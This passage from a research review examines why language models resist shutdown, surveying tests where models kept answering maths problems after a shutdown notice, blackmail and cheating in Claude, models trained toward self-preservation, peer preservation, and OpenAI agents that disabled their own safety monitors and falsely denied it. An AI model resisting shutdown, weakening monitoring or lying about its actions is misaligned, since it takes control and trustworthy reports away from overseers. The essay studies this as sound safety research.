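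*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's procedure much more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. In Gemma-2-27B before any post-training, the main axis of the emotion representations correlated with the human ratings at .72, so the structure can come from pre-training alone. Some of it is already present in the numbers that the model assigns to individual word fragments before it takes context into account, where the correlation is .48.

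Anthropic also traces Claude's emotion directions to pre-training. Post-training made some of them more active, such as "gloomy" and "reflective", and others less active, such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

Neither replication tested whether the directions affect behaviour, and Choi and Weber (2026) note in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* that probes alone can't show this. The valence axis is well supported across several models, but the evidence on blackmail and cheating still comes only from one company's study of its own model.

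### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Other researchers have studied shutdown without looking inside the model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message saying that it would shut down when it asked for the next problem. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

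Rates of shutdown resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt said to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the prompt had given the models conflicting instructions, telling them both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. When the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, none of the three models they tested resisted. This remained true when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. The models also complied every time when the shutdown notice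 arrived after they had finished the problems.

Thorstad draws on this reply to argue that the tests are weak evidence of a future catastrophe. He adds that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models, and that the task gave the models no opportunity to do serious harm.

The reply is good evidence that these models don't have a strong, general wish to survive. But it doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which requires only that an agent's current task gives it a reason to keep running. The models stopped resisting once they had finished the task or knew that allowing shutdown took priority over it, as we would expect if they had resisted for the sake of the task. The success of clearer instructions is reassuring about shutdown, but less so about harmful shortcuts in general, because developers can forbid in advance only the ones they have thought of.

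One result is harder to explain by the task alone. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown tests, found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. The task could still explain at least part of this apparent fear of death, because only a model that might run again could finish its problems later.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious gaps. A common gap is that researchers can't be sure that behaviour in an artificial test would also occur in ordinary use.

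### Three explanations

A language model may act to preserve itself because, like the coffee robot, it reasons that being shut down would stop it from completing its task. Threats and failures may instead activate emotion-like states that the model learned from human writing, and these states may push it towards drastic action. The model may also be playing a character and doing what it has learned such a character would do.

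The character explanation rests on an idea developed in *The persona selection model*, that the assistant is one of many characters a model has learned to portray. Stories about AI often include a machine that fights for its existence, so a model might draw on them when a scene looks similar. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who believe the blackmail came from internet text portraying AI as evil and "interested in self-preservation".

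Training experiments give this explanation some support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced their misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in the opposite direction, in which researchers trained models on answers that argued against shutting the model down. Some answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing, while others mentioned only practical losses, such as unfinished work. The answers with a personal stake produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour in later conversations. One of these models, acting as a university help desk, repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running, although the user kept asking only for a short incident note.

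If the task explanation were complete, the personal stake should have made little difference, because both kinds of answer contained the practical reasons for continuing. But the researchers had trained these models to preserve themselves, so the experiment shows how a model could acquire such a tendency, not how common it is.

The three explanations can all be partly true. A character can be desperate and also reason carefully about how to avoid replacement. Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as a character with "functional emotions". The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict when only one part of the situation changes.

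| Change to the situation | Reasoning from a task | Emotion-like states | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished, or another system will finish it | No resistance | Resistance may continue if the situation still seems threatening | Depends on the character |
| Researchers steer the model with "calm" | Little change | Less resistance | Little change, unless steering alters the character |
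| The model plays a different character with the same task | Little change | Little change, unless the emotion also changes | Possibly a large change |

Existing results fit different explanations. In the maths test, resistance disappeared when the task was finished, as the task explanation predicts. In the blackmail test, adding "calm" reduced blackmail while the emails stayed the same, as the emotion explanation predicts. The tests used different models and situations, so each explanation could be right in its own setting. The blackmail scenario had a personal enemy and a countdown, while the maths test had little to cause desperation.

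*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that helps to separate the effect of a model's task from the effect of its role. The model has to recommend whether to keep an existing AI system or replace it. The performance figures stay the same, but in one version the model is the existing system and in the other it is the possible replacement. If only the task determined its answer, the model should make the same recommendation in both roles. If it favours whichever system it is assigned to be, its role is influencing its answer. This would count against the explanation that the model is only carrying out its task, but it wouldn't distinguish something like fear of replacement from acting out the role.

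Some models also protect other models, which University of California researchers call peer preservation (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Reasoning about how to complete a task explains this behaviour well only if the other model is useful for the task. A model's fear for itself doesn't explain it, but something like sympathy might, and so might playing a loyal character.

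### OpenAI's over-persistent agents

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during routine internal programming work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguards in place but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it hadn't weakened them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

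These cases occurred in real work, so they usefully supplement the artificial tests. They fit the task explanation fairly well, because both agents appear to have been trying to do what they thought the instructions required. No one had threatened to replace them, and the situations did not much resemble stories about rebellious machines. The false denial is harder to explain. It might have helped to get the work accepted, or the agent might have given an inaccurate account of what it had done.

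The emotion explanation remains possible because Claude's cheating shows that a state like desperation can influence a model without appearing in its text, and repeated obstacles during a programming job could activate such a state. OpenAI could measure similar directions in its own models during such incidents. A rise in activation along these directions just before the agent weakened the monitoring would support this explanation, but steering would still be needed to show that the state contributed to the decision.

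Neither case is clear evidence of self-preservation, since weakening a monitor doesn't keep an agent running unless someone would otherwise have used the monitor to stop it. An agent might also remove a safeguard because it interferes with its work. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the job with a monitor that can stop the agent but doesn't interfere with the work, and comparing the results with those from a monitor that interferes but can't stop anything.

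### How to tell the explanations apart

A single experiment could vary the task, the emotion and the character independently. Suppose a model is translating a long report when it receives notice that it will shut down in ten minutes. In some trials, another system will finish the translation equally well, and in others nobody will. In some trials, the researchers steer the model towards "calm" or "desperate". The prompt presents the model either as its usual assistant character or as a computer from a science-fiction film. The prompt shouldn't say whether shutdown or the translation takes priority, because a clear instruction might eliminate resistance to shutdown and leave nothing to compare.

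If the model resisted shutdown only when no other system could take over, whatever its character and emotional state, it would be resisting in order to get the translation finished. If "calm" reduced resistance by a similar amount for both characters and both versions of the task, that would support the emotion explanation. If the assistant and the film computer resisted to very different degrees, with the emotion directions at similar levels, that would support the character explanation. The results might also be mixed. For example, "desperate" might increase resistance only when no other system could finish the translation, which would suggest that the state strengthens a reason the task already provides.

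The researchers would need to check that steering hadn't changed what the model believed. They could ask it how much time remained and whether anyone would finish the translation. If steering with "desperate" led it to expect the translation to fail, more resistance could be a reasonable response to a false belief. They should also remove the emotion directions in some trials, because the desperation direction might be like Gemma's preference direction, which had a much larger effect when added than when removed.

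Williams distinguishes a model that briefly plays along with what a prompt seems to call for from one that always speaks as a particular character, such as the assistant. If a model is playing along, it should resist shutdown less when the notice reads like routine maintenance than when it reads like the start of a thriller. If the resistance comes from the assistant character, it should be similar in both cases but change when the model adopts another character.

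Researchers would have to repeat these experiments as training methods change. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that post-training gives a model goals that don't belong to any character it plays, and that longer post-training will make models less like characters. A model trained mainly to complete long tasks might then resist shutdown to finish its task, even if an earlier model had resisted because it was playing a character.
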